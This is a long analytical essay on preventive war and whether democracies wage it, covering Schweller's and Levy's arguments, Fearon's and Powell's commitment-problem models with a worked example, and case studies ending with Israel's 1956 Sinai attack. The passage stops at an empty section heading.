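# Do Democracies Wage Preventive War? Israel's Record from 1956 to 2025 as a Test

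## What preventive war is and why states consider it

A preventive war is a war that a state starts mainly to stop an adverse shift in military power. The attacker, called the declining state, expects a rival, the rising state, to gain strength relative to it, and prefers to fight while the odds are still good. A state can be declining even while its own army grows, if its rival's army is growing faster. Political scientists disagree about whether democracies start preventive wars. Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy had ever done so. Critics' most common counterexample is Israel, which attacked Egypt in 1956 and 1967 and bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

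### Prevention and preemption

In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy sums up the declining state's reasoning as "better now than later". Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a clear example. Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, and Japanese leaders feared what Russia could do in East Asia once these projects were finished.

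A preventive strike has the same aim as a preventive war but a limited target, usually one facility or weapons programme, and may or may not lead to war. Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor is one example.

A state attacks preemptively when it believes that its enemy is about to attack and wants the advantage of striking first. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), gives Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 as his example. A preemptor would rather avoid war but thinks that one is coming anyway, whereas a state with a preventive motive wants a war soon to avoid a worse one later.

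A state that wants a war does not always attack first. On Levy's reading, German leaders in 1914 wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, partly because the Social Democrats would vote to fund only a defensive war. Who attacked first is therefore weak evidence of motive. So are public justifications, since a government bent on conquest has good reason to call its war preventive. According to the foreword of a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, officials and many analysts in the American debate of the 2000s also confused the terms, speaking of preemption, which is uncontroversial, when the real argument was about prevention.

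The usual threshold for calling a conflict a war comes from the Correlates of War project, a collection of data on wars since 1816 that J. David Singer and Melvin Small began. Under the project's rules, which Meredith Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War*, an interstate war requires sustained combat between the armed forces of states and at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months across all participants. The count includes soldiers who die of wounds or of disease in the war zone but excludes civilians, so a bombing campaign that kills mostly civilians can stay below the threshold. The target's response also matters, since the same attack may start a war if the target fights back but remain a strike if it does not.

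Levy prefers to treat prevention as a motive or strategy rather than a type of war. The label "preventive war" combines a cause with an outcome, although most wars have several causes, and it does not specify how much the preventive motive must have mattered. The label would be fair if that motive were enough to cause a war by itself, but Levy can think of no such case. It may mislead when the motive was necessary but not sufficient, because other causes may have been just as necessary. Levy's example is Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt.

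Even the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, a plain case of preventive war, is difficult to classify. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) attributes the war largely to a misjudgment by Russian leaders. They rejected repeated Japanese offers of compromise because they believed Japan would not dare to attack. This misjudgment and Japan's preventive motive could both have contributed to the war. Calling a war preventive means judging which causes mattered most, which requires evidence of how leaders reasoned in private.

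Levy keeps the term "preventive war" as shorthand, but only for military responses to a shift in military power. Other scholars define it more broadly. Jonathan Renshon, for instance, includes action to forestall any grave threat to national security, even a loss of prestige. Levy objects that such definitions group too many different things together. They would also make it much easier to find democracies that have fought preventive wars, so whether democracies wage such wars depends partly on the definition used.

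### The commitment problem

A shift in power does not explain a war by itself. War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to settle on roughly those terms without fighting. The rising state has a particular reason to offer such a deal, since it does not want to fight while it is weak. Fearon argued that a commitment problem prevents the deal, because the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

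Suppose two states divide the revenue of a disputed province every year. This year the declining state would probably win a war, so it can insist on a large share. Next year the rising state will be stronger and will demand more, and the declining state will agree because a war would go badly for it. Both governments can foresee this. The rising state can promise not to demand more, but no higher authority can enforce the promise, and the rising state will gain by breaking it next year. The most it can offer now is all of this year's revenue. The declining state will attack if that revenue, plus the smaller share it expects in later years, is worth less to it than a war now.

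In Fearon's account, a declining state goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It need not expect an attack. This can happen even when both states judge the balance of power correctly and neither is unusually aggressive. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

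Fearon also describes two ways to avoid preventive war. The rising state can give away or limit the sources of its new strength, as European states did when they let rivals take compensating territory. Or the declining state can find a way to commit itself to fight later rather than yield, which keeps its bargaining position from falling. Fearon doubts that preventive logic alone produced the First World War. Before 1914, Russia could not credibly promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans, and this made German leaders readier to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

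Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. His general condition compares two quantities: the change in power from one period to the next, and the surplus from peace, meaning whatever is left of the stake after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. If the change is larger than the surplus, no credible offer can prevent war. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition reduces to

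Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the stake, a shift of about 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a third, the shift must exceed 50 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough. Speed matters because the comparison is made period by period. A rise of 40 points in one step may cause a war that the same rise, spread over many years, would not, since the rising state can then pay its rival off as it goes.

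### A worked example

In a simple two-period model, each period has a stake worth 1, and a war in the first period decides who gets both stakes. The declining state would win that war with probability 0.8, but a war in the second period with probability only 0.4. Fighting either war would reduce its payoff by 0.1.

War now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining state. Under peace, the rising state can offer it at most the whole stake today, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will offer just enough to make fighting pointless, which is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so the declining state attacks.

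If war also lowers the rising state's payoff by 0.1, that state can expect only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting. Both states would do better under a treaty that gave the declining state 1.6 and the rising state 0.4 over the two periods. But the treaty would require the rising state to hand over 0.6 tomorrow, when 0.3 will be enough to avoid war.

Now suppose the declining state is a democracy whose voters punish a government for starting an unprovoked war, and that the size of this punishment is 0.3.

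| Chance of winning later | Political penalty | Value of war now | Value of peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 1.5 | 1.3 | war |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | peace |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | war |

The penalty raises the fall in the declining state's chances needed to trigger an attack from more than 0.2 to more than 0.5. It therefore prevents an attack when those chances will fall from 0.8 to 0.4, but not when they will fall from 0.8 to 0.1. If democracy imposes such a penalty, democracies will start preventive wars less often than other states in the same position, but they will still attack when the shift in power is large enough.

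That conclusion has a limit, because a penalty above 0.5 would rule out a preventive attack however steep the decline. The rising state cannot take more than the whole of tomorrow's stake, so peace is never worth less than 1 here. Anyone who claims that no democracy ever starts a preventive war has to believe the penalty is that large. The required penalty grows, and becomes harder to believe, as the future at stake gets longer. With ten periods instead of two, and a later chance of winning of 0.1, it would have to exceed 6.1.

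The result depends largely on two assumptions. One is that voters punish only a war begun before the shift, because they would see a later war as resistance to a rival's demands. If they punished every war equally, the rising state would know it and would offer nothing after the shift. The value of peace in the middle row of the table would then drop to 1.0, and the declining state would attack after all. Only a specific dislike of unprovoked war restrains the declining state in this example, because a general dislike of war weakens its bargaining position later by as much as it discourages fighting now.

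The other assumption, also Fearon's, is that the rising state makes the offers. Powell has the declining state make them instead, so it keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war later. If the rising state would also lose 0.1 by fighting, the declining state's payoff from peace in the first row rises to 1.5, the same as its payoff from war. Under Powell's assumption, preventive war is still possible but requires a larger shift in power, and ordinary reluctance to fight helps prevent it.

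### When the motive is strongest

Many shifts in power do not lead to war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from building nuclear weapons. Levy's two articles explain what strengthens or weakens the motive for preventive war.

The most obvious factor is the size of the shift, since a bigger one threatens a worse defeat or heavier concessions later. A fast shift leaves less time to arm or find allies, and leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise tend to judge by how fast it is rising. It also matters whether leaders expect the shift to last. Britain in the mid-1930s expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and Levy regards this as the critical factor behind appeasement.

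A fairly small shift in power can also be enough if it carries the rival across a threshold. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. In 1994, the prospect of a North Korean bomb led American officials to debate a strike. An arms deal or a new railway can have the same effect. Levy points out that the standard statistical measures of national power mostly miss such jumps, which is a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on those measures.

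A declining state has a stronger motive for preventive war when it expects the rising state to be hostile, for example because the two have a territorial dispute or a long record of conflict. This is consistent with Fearon's argument, which doesn't require the rising state to bear any ill will but does require the two states to have something to bargain over. If they have little in dispute, the declining state has little to lose from its neighbour's rise.

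A declining state is also more likely to consider preventive war when it lacks alternatives. Allies, new weapons or economic recovery would improve its later position and so weaken the case for fighting now.

Finally, a state must have good odds of winning if it fights now. This is why weak states rarely attack stronger ones that are pulling further ahead, although Japan did so in 1941. For a limited strike, the state must consider whether the target will retaliate, whether the bombs will destroy what matters, and how soon the target can rebuild. If it can rebuild within a few years, Levy writes, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk.

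Domestic politics and psychology also affect the decision, and they may push leaders in opposite directions. A leader who starts a war is held responsible for it at once, while a successor may have to deal with the consequences of waiting. This should discourage preventive war, especially where voters can remove a government. But psychologists have found that people take larger gambles to avoid losses than to make gains, so a leader who expects only decline may be more willing to risk war. In 1987 Levy thought it reasonable to suppose that the preventive motive was weaker in democracies. By 2011 he had concluded that it was too strong to say democracies "never" wage preventive war, but he thought they might well be more constrained than other states and that this hypothesis was worth testing.

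## The argument that democracies avoid preventive war

Many declining states have not attacked a rising challenger while they could still win, though a dominant state would do so if power alone decided the matter. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, Schweller attributed the difference to the declining state's regime. He argued that authoritarian leaders in decline have preferred preventive war, while democracies have made concessions, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces. American diplomats and strategists had long said, mostly in passing, that a democracy could not fight such a war. Schweller proposed a mechanism to explain the idea and checked it against more than three centuries of great-power politics.

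### What holds a democratic government back

The mechanism has three parts: the cost of war to voters, their moral objection to unprovoked killing, and the openness of democratic government.

A war against a strong rival brings conscription, higher taxes, a wartime economy and many deaths. In a democracy, the people who bear these burdens can vote the government out. The political scientist Scott Silverstone explains in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) why a preventive war should be especially hard to justify to voters. The enemy has not attacked, so the government can only predict a future danger. If the war succeeds, that danger never appears, and the government cannot prove that it was real.

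According to Philipp Fuerst's *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (2010), Schweller thought that citizens of liberal states object to preventive war on moral grounds because they treat international politics as an extension of their own society and deny that fear for its survival gives a state the right to attack. A preventive war kills many people only on the assumption that future safety requires it. Schweller drew on Bernard Brodie, one of the founders of nuclear strategy, who doubted that Americans could start such a war and then return to normal life "free of guilt as well as of fear". He also drew on the realist Hans Morgenthau, who thought Americans could accept war only as "a natural catastrophe or as the evil deed of another nation".

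Democratic institutions also make a surprise attack hard to prepare. The historian Alfred Vagts called the case for preventive war "basically aristocratic", because its advocates made it in secret councils and rarely in public. The American diplomat George Kennan argued that such a war needs secrecy, flexibility and quick decisions, which a government with separate branches and many participants cannot manage. A legislature may also block the attack.

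These restraints are not equally convincing. Silverstone points out that fear of the costs applies to any war, not just preventive ones. If it were the main restraint, democracies should fight fewer wars of every kind, but, as Levy and Joseph Gochal objected, they fight about as often as other states. Levy does see strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war, but a leader who expects to win may not fear this.

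Kennan's point about secrecy depends heavily on the American constitution. In a parliamentary system such as Israel's, a prime minister with a secure majority may need to persuade only a handful of ministers. The moral objection is therefore the most important part of the argument, since it is the only part that objects to unprovoked war itself. It is also the hardest to observe, because a government that decides against war for practical reasons may prefer to give moral ones.

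### What each pair of regimes should do

Schweller's model uses the regimes of both states to predict how the declining one will respond. Steven Walker (2008) sets out its predictions in *Strategies of Prevention*, and the table pairs them with well-known examples.

| Declining state | Rising state | Predicted response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Democracy | Accommodation | Britain and the United States in the late nineteenth century |
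| Democracy | Non-democracy | Defensive alliance, with arming at home if voters will pay for it | The United States and the Soviet Union after 1945 |
| Non-democracy | Either | Preventive war or defensive alliance | Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 |

Democracies find it hard to arm, as they find it hard to go to war, because voters are unwilling to pay for either. Schweller quotes Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, answering Winston Churchill's charge that he should have rearmed faster in 1935. Baldwin told the House of Commons that he could think of nothing more certain to lose him the election than a call to rearm against Germany. When voters refuse both war and rearmament, their government has to rely on allies and concessions.

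The model allows for declining autocracies that do not attack. Schweller's example is France under Napoleon III, which stood aside in 1866 while Prussia and Austria fought over who would lead Germany.

To test the model, Schweller listed the preventive wars that great powers fought between 1665 and 1945. Non-democracies started all of them. He also classified the power shifts among great powers from 1665 to 1990. Declining democracies generally accommodated rising democracies and looked for allies against rising non-democracies, as the model predicts.

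The pattern is weaker evidence than the length of the period suggests, because for most of those years hardly any great power was a democracy, so democracies had few chances to start a preventive war. How much it proves that they started none also depends on how often other states start such wars. Suppose democracies have faced ten adverse shifts in power. If non-democracies respond to one such shift in ten with a preventive war, and democracies behave the same way, there is about a 35% chance that democracies would have started none. If the rate were one in three, that chance would be below 2%.

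Walker's findings suggest that the lower rate may be more accurate. He studied Britain from 1816 to 1914, Russia from 1816 to 1997 and the United States from 1816 to 1996 as each declined relative to various rivals, and found no case in which any of them launched a general preventive war. Russia, an autocracy for nearly all of that time, often did nothing about rising powers. In 1939 it signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, although accommodation is the one response that Schweller's model rules out for a non-democracy. Walker did not study Germany or Japan, the countries with the worst records, as declining states, so his cases cannot show that autocracies are as restrained as democracies. They do suggest that preventive war between great powers is rare under any regime, and that the survey is a weaker test than it looks.

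### How far the claim reaches

Schweller wrote in his abstract that no democracy had ever initiated a preventive war, but his argument in the article is narrower. He surveyed only great powers and used the Correlates of War threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, which excludes most limited strikes. He also left out colonial conquest, because an empire's power over its subjects differs from one state's influence over another.

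Schweller's most important limit on the argument is that it applies only to power shifts between states of roughly equal strength. He wrote that public opinion keeps the peace only when people expect heavy losses in the war. If a democracy expects to defeat a much weaker state with few losses, he saw no reason why public opinion should make it more peaceful than an autocracy. Fuerst complains that many scholars ignore this limit and credit Schweller with the view that democracies never fight preventive wars. The wording of the abstract makes that an easy mistake.

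This limit excludes wars that the declining state could still win easily, which are many of the cases in which preventive war is most tempting. Under Schweller's argument, a democracy in that position has little reason to hold back. The claim therefore does not cover the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which 77% of the Senate and 69% of the House of Representatives voted to authorise. It covers only wars against strong opponents, which a cautious dictator might also hesitate to start.

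Fuerst also questions using relative strength to measure a war's burden. Domestic politics may make even a small war a heavy burden for a powerful state, while a weaker state may tolerate heavy losses. If the burden on voters is what matters, it would be better to ask directly how heavy a burden a government expected the war to be.

### The Israeli exception

Schweller discussed Israel even though it falls outside these limits. It is not a great power, and the 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor killed far fewer than 1,000 soldiers. Fuerst reports that Schweller treated that raid and the 1982 invasion of Lebanon as exceptions, and Schweller's notes also cite a study of Israel's decision for war in 1956. He seems to have expected the restraints to work in democracies of any size. That makes Israel a fair test of the mechanism, although its record cannot refute a claim about great powers.

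He explained this by arguing that Israel is an unusual democracy. Constant external pressure and the tragic history of the Jewish people, he wrote, had shaped its domestic structures "in ways characteristic of authoritarian regimes". As a result, "liberal moral values, party politics, pacifist public opinion, and liberal complaisance" were largely absent. By complaisance he meant the relaxed attitude to foreign dangers that he saw in other liberal states. He noted that military spending averaged 49.8% of Israel's national budget from 1966 to 1975. He also noted that the Israelites under King David had fought two preventive wars.

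The spending figure is good evidence that Israelis lived under severe threat, but not that they lacked party politics. Israel held contested elections and often had quarrelsome coalition governments. In 1977 voters removed the party that had led every government since independence. That election brought to power Menachem Begin, who ordered both the 1981 raid and the 1982 invasion. Levy and Gochal raise a different problem. The attacks of 1956 and 1981 were popular at home, although Schweller expects leaders to fear the voters.

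The argument also risks being circular. If an attack counts as evidence that a state is not really democratic, no attack can count against the theory. Schweller's explanation avoids this only if critics can check it without using the attacks themselves as evidence, for instance by asking whether the opposition, the press and the cabinet were free to object and whether anyone listened.

Read charitably, the passage on Israel makes the theory conditional, with democratic restraint working but wearing down under long exposure to danger. This is plausible, and the cases can test it. But hostile neighbours and a lack of allies, which give a state strong reasons to consider preventive war, would also wear down its restraint. Democracy would then restrain mainly those states that had little reason to attack in the first place.

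### Britain and France in 1936

On 7 March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, a part of Germany bordering France where the treaties after the First World War had banned them. Germany was rearming quickly, and holding the Rhineland would make Germany much harder to attack later. Britain and France protested but did not use force. Schweller sees this as a case of two democracies passing up a preventive war against a dangerous rival of comparable strength.

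The British evidence for public reluctance is strong. Anthony Eden, who was foreign secretary at the time, later wrote in his memoirs that Hitler ought to have been "called to order, if need be forcibly", at his first breach of an agreement, but that "literally nobody" in Britain was prepared to do it. Even the most warlike wanted to go to the League of Nations, which would not have endorsed force. Eden had reason to spread the responsibility, but Baldwin's remark about rearmament is also evidence of public reluctance.

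Historians disagree about whether an attack would have worked. Schweller acknowledges an "impressive dissenting view" from Stephen Schuker, who argued that Germany was by then far stronger than France and Britain combined, and that the last chances to stop it had come in the first half of the decade. Williamson Murray thought that the Allies could have beaten Germany as late as 1938. If Schuker is right, democracy isn't needed to explain the decision of 1936, because a weaker state should not start a preventive war. But that would still leave unexplained why the same two democracies also did nothing in the years before 1936.

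Norrin Ripsman and Levy offer another explanation for Britain, that its leaders used appeasement to gain time to rearm because they expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. If so, the British case is not evidence of how democracy affects a government that wants a preventive war, since Britain's government did not want one. The explanation does not automatically apply to France, because the French most feared the growing German army, while the British most feared German air power.

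Silverstone emphasises what leaders expected after a victory. In his account, the British thought force would not solve their security problems and would leave behind an unstable postwar order that few would accept as legitimate. He adds that British and French leaders feared an attack would weaken domestic support for the war effort. Only this last concern is specifically about democracy, since an autocrat can also worry about the peace settlement. Levy considers the argument important but wants more evidence for it in the 1936 case and others.

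Germany's breach of a treaty in this crisis counts against Schweller's moral argument, because Britain and France could have presented an attack as enforcement. They still refused, though this was about as close to a provoked preventive war as a democracy is likely to get. Their reluctance looks like an aversion to war in general. Such an aversion is dangerous, because a rising state that knows its rival will not attack has little reason to limit its demands. Fuerst argues that Germany exploited France's unwillingness to fight, first in the Rhineland and then in 1938, when it annexed the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia.

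### The United States and its nuclear lead

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it kept a large lead for some years afterwards. It expected to lose that lead to a state it regarded as a mortal enemy. No democratic great power has had a clearer motive for preventive war, but the United States did not attack.

Many Americans thought the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it acquired nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before that state could become a threat. Silverstone takes the remark from the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work shows how seriously American officials took preventive arguments. Months after the war ended, a military intelligence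 committee recommended a nuclear strike if Soviet industry and science advanced far enough to make an eventual attack on the United States possible. Some advocates made a moral case. The political scientist James Burnham argued that a sudden attack was a duty if it would save lives overall. Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, also favoured preventive action while the Soviet Union had none.

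Before 1949, however, the United States could not have done what advocates of preventive war wanted. In April 1947 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that no bomb was ready for immediate use, and by July the arsenal held only 13. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the defense secretary and the air force chief of staff urged Truman to consider a plan for about 100 atomic strikes on the Soviet Union, but the country had only 50 bombs and 32 aircraft to carry them. Planners doubted that a strike on this scale would prevent a Soviet counterattack in Europe. Silverstone concludes that American moral limits "were never truly put to the test" in these years. Truman also felt less urgency because he believed the American lead would last a long time. But he made no crash effort to acquire the forces for a preventive war, and he spent considerable time on a plan to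 put all nuclear weapons under international control.

The better test came in 1950, once the Soviet Union had the bomb. In April, government officials completed NSC-68, a secret paper that became the basis of American strategy in the Cold War. They put the Soviet arsenal at 10 to 20 bombs and expected it to reach 200 by the middle of 1954, enough to deliver 100 to targets in the United States. Despite expecting such a large and rapid shift in power, they rejected preventive war, arguing that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". The outbreak of the Korean War in June renewed interest in the idea. Later that year the commandant of the Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, spoke publicly in favour of preventive war, and Truman dismissed him. Truman told the public that such a war was "the weapon of dictators,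 not of free democratic countries".

NSC-68 was secret, so it was not written simply to appeal to the public, and this makes it the best evidence for Schweller's moral restraint. It is poor evidence for an electoral restraint, which would require voters to punish the government for attacking. The same passage predicts that Americans "would probably rally in support of the war effort", though they would suffer for it morally.

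President Eisenhower came closer to accepting preventive war before he too rejected it. In September 1953, soon after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon, he wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles about the burden of an endless arms race. If that burden became unbearable, he wrote, the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. By December 1954, official policy was that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war. Eisenhower's letter shows that a democratic leader can take preventive war seriously and even put the case for it in moral terms.

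Scholars disagree about how much the moral objection mattered. Of the three studies that Silverstone considers the most thorough, one attributes American restraint to democratic norms, while the other two, including Trachtenberg's, conclude that norms and practical military reasons both played a part. Stephen Van Evera, whose theory predicts that states will attack before a window of opportunity closes, accepts that the United States did not. According to Fuerst, he explains that the American advantage in 1952–1954 was only moderate and that the costs of war looked high. This explanation and the one based on norms both predict restraint, so the outcome alone cannot decide between them. The documents show that the moral objection was real, but not that it would have been enough to prevent an attack if victory had been easy and certain.

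*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, describes the American debate over China's nuclear programme from 1960 to 1964. Officials in the Kennedy administration studied military and covert action against Chinese nuclear sites. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in helping. A State Department analyst argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

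China was much weaker than the United States, and the plans were for strikes on a few sites, so Schweller's argument did not imply that the United States would hold back. It held back anyway, largely for reasons an autocracy could share: the shift in power was modest, an attack risked escalation, and it had no partner. The episode also weakens Kennan's claim about secrecy, because American officials discussed a surprise attack for years largely out of public view.

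In a later book that Fuerst reviews, Silverstone found that the norm against preventive war was deeply rooted in the American political elite until the 1960s, then weakened as people came to fear the spread of nuclear weapons and the intentions of "rogue states". Fuerst objects that Silverstone does not explain why the norm weakened, which leaves open the possibility that it lasted only while it was convenient.

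Silverstone's polling evidence suggests that people oppose preventive war in general but are more willing to support it against a specific threat. The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* gives figures from his research. Before the invasion of Iraq, 66% of Americans preferred deterrence and 25% preferred preventive war. In November 2003, 76% agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat. But when the questions described a specific threat, support for preventive war rose sharply. A government that wants a preventive war therefore only has to persuade its citizens that a particular danger is an exception to their principles.

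### Three claims and four questions

Readers have taken at least three different claims from this debate, and each needs different evidence.

The absolute claim is that no democracy ever starts a preventive war. A single clear counterexample would refute it, and Israel could provide one. Levy (2008), in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, his presidential address to the International Studies Association, challenged the idea that democracies are so tightly constrained. In Fuerst's summary of the argument, American leaders justified the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 partly by pointing to the danger of an Iraqi nuclear weapon. Whether or not they were sincere, politicians would not use preventive arguments to win support if voters found preventive war abhorrent. Levy's verdict that the absolute claim is too strong seems right even before examining Israel's record, because the restraint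 Schweller describes depends on the expected losses from war and will fail when those are low.

The great-power claim is that no democratic great power starts a preventive war against a rival of comparable strength. This is the version that remains after applying Schweller's limits. Neither Israel's actions nor an American attack on a much weaker state can refute it. The claim is therefore easier to defend, but it is also harder to test, because there have been few democratic great powers and all of them have had practical reasons to avoid war with an equal.

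The probabilistic claim is that democracies start preventive wars less often than other states in the same position. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state during most of the Second World War, made a version of it when he said that democracies do not engage in preventive attacks "except with great difficulty". This is the version Levy thought worth testing. Individual cases cannot settle it, because it is about rates, but they can show whether the supposed restraints operate at all. The cases must include decisions not to attack, because a study of wars alone would miss every occasion on which the restraints worked.

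Four questions make the cases comparable:

1. Was the motive preventive? The best evidence is what leaders said to one another in private about the future balance of power, and whether they would have attacked without the expected shift. The answer may be a matter of degree.

2. Was it a war? A preventive strike may show that a democracy will use force preventively, but it does not refute a claim about wars.

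3. Did democratic institutions restrain the decision? Ministers, legislators, voters or the press may have stopped an attack, delayed it or made it smaller. They may also have had no chance to object, or have demanded it.

4. What did it cost the leaders? Schweller's argument requires them to expect punishment at home. If governments that launch preventive attacks keep their majorities, or lose office only when the fighting goes badly, then voters are judging the result and not the decision to attack first.

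## Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956

On 29 October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai Peninsula, and two days later Britain and France joined the attack. Israeli leaders called the invasion self-defence, although Menachem Begin, as prime minister in 1982, counted it among Israel's wars of choice. The invasion is hard to reconcile with the claim that no democracy starts a preventive war, because Egypt had bought many Soviet weapons a year earlier and Israel attacked before the Egyptian army had learned to use them.

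### The Czech arms deal

From 1950 Britain, France and the United States restricted arms sales to the Middle East, hoping to prevent another war between Israel and its neighbours. On 27 September 1955 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that he would buy Soviet weapons through Czechoslovakia instead. The Center for Israel Education's *Nasser and Naguib* puts the reported value at more than $83 million and lists tanks, MiG-15 jet fighters and heavy bombers. Laron (2007), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, writes that the quantity and quality of the weapons would tip the balance in favour of the Arab states.

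David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister and defence minister during the war, later explained the danger to the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in a speech reproduced in COJS's *March 5, 1957 The Suez Canal War*. He said Egypt had destroyers, submarines and heavy tanks, and that its Soviet jets were better and more numerous than Israel's. Israel's regular army was small, so its defence depended on calling up reserves. Egyptian bombers could disrupt the call-up by hitting airfields and the coastal cities where most Israelis lived. Although Ben-Gurion was justifying a war he had started, Israel did have the weakness he described.

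The deal would not take full effect at once, because Egypt first had to train crews and organise units around unfamiliar equipment. *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* (Laron, 2009) cites Czechoslovak and Soviet reports that Egypt had serious difficulty doing this. Israeli military intelligence still judged the Egyptian army no match for Israel's.

Laron's findings are evidence against the common view that Israel attacked because it feared an impending Egyptian attack. They are consistent with a preventive motive, since Israel had reason to fight while it was still the stronger side. The preventive explanation would be doubtful only if Israeli leaders had believed that Egypt would never master its new weapons.

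Israel had also helped bring about the deal. On the night of 28 February 1955, Israeli troops raided the Gaza Strip, then under Egyptian rule, and killed 34 Egyptian soldiers. Nasser said this defeat had convinced him he needed better weapons. Some Israeli scholars argue that Egypt had concluded the deal before the raid, but Laron found that serious negotiations began only in April. Nasser also feared the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance that he thought Britain and the United States were using to isolate him, so the raid was one of several causes. But it shows that a power shift can be partly a reaction to the declining state's own use of force, which the simple bargaining models leave out.

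### Two rejected plans and a secret agreement

Moshe Dayan, the army's chief of staff, already wanted another war before Nasser announced the deal. *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7* (Golani, 2010) reports that Dayan thought Israel was losing the deterrence it had gained by winning the war of 1948–49. He wanted a "second round" soon, preferably against Egypt, Israel's most powerful enemy. Ben-Gurion accepted that another war was coming but considered it much riskier than Dayan did. Moshe Sharett, who was prime minister until November 1955 and then foreign minister, hoped that the Arab states would eventually accept Israel's existence. He opposed starting a war while that hope remained.

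At first the cabinet decided against attacking Egypt. On 29 March 1955 Ben-Gurion, then defence minister, proposed invading the Gaza Strip, but Sharett won a majority against the plan. Later that year the army prepared Operation Omer, a plan to seize the Straits of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to Israeli ships. The straits were the only sea route from Israel's southern port of Eilat to the Red Sea, and Dayan and Ben-Gurion knew seizing them might lead to a full war. The cabinet postponed the operation and eventually cancelled it.

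Historians disagree about why Israel did not carry out the plan. Lahav (2015), in *The Suez Crisis of 1956 and Its Aftermath*, credits Sharett with leading the cabinet against it. According to Golani, Sharett took the blame, but the arms deal had stopped the operation. Ben-Gurion told the government and the army that Israel would do nothing that might lead to war until it had a "counter arms deal" of its own. At about the same time, Laron notes, he told Dayan to prepare for war the following summer. The two instructions were consistent, because Ben-Gurion wanted to delay war until Israel was better armed, but not so long that Egypt would be ready.

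Israel got its weapons from France. Dayan and Shimon Peres, the director-general of the defence ministry, persuaded French officials that the two countries had a common enemy in Nasser, whom the French blamed for supporting the rebellion in Algeria. The two sides signed a secret agreement on 26 June 1956, and the first shipment reached Israel on 24 July. Two days later Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France began planning to retake the canal and overthrow him, but they needed a pretext, and the French suggested that Israel could supply one.

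The three governments worked out the plan in a villa at Sèvres, near Paris, between 22 and 24 October. *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (Shlaim, 1997) reconstructs the talks from participants' diaries, notes and memoirs. Ben-Gurion disliked the French scheme because Israel would look like the aggressor while Britain posed as a peacemaker. He also feared that Egypt would bomb Israeli cities before British aircraft intervened. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, insisted that only "a real act of war" by Israel would justify intervention.

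Dayan found a way to satisfy both men. Israel would drop paratroopers at the Mitla Pass, about thirty miles from the canal, and send a mechanised brigade towards them. This would look threatening enough to give Britain and France their excuse, and they would begin bombing within 36 hours. France agreed to station fighter planes with Israeli markings in Israel and to protect the Israeli coast with its navy.

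Ben-Gurion, the French foreign minister Christian Pineau and a British official, Patrick Dean, signed the resulting protocol on 24 October. Israel would attack on the evening of 29 October. Britain and France would then call on both armies to withdraw ten miles from the canal and demand that Egypt accept a temporary occupation of key positions along it. They expected Egypt to refuse and would attack it early on 31 October.

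The war broadly followed the plan, although the British bombing started late. By 6 November Israel had taken the Sinai as far as the approaches to the canal. Egypt had moved troops out of the peninsula to guard against a British and French landing, and had put few of its new weapons into service. Ben-Gurion gave Israel's losses as 170 killed. Egypt lost many more, and the Correlates of War project lists the conflict as an interstate war, so we cannot dismiss the case as too small, as we can Israel's later strikes on reactors.

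### Evidence of a preventive motive

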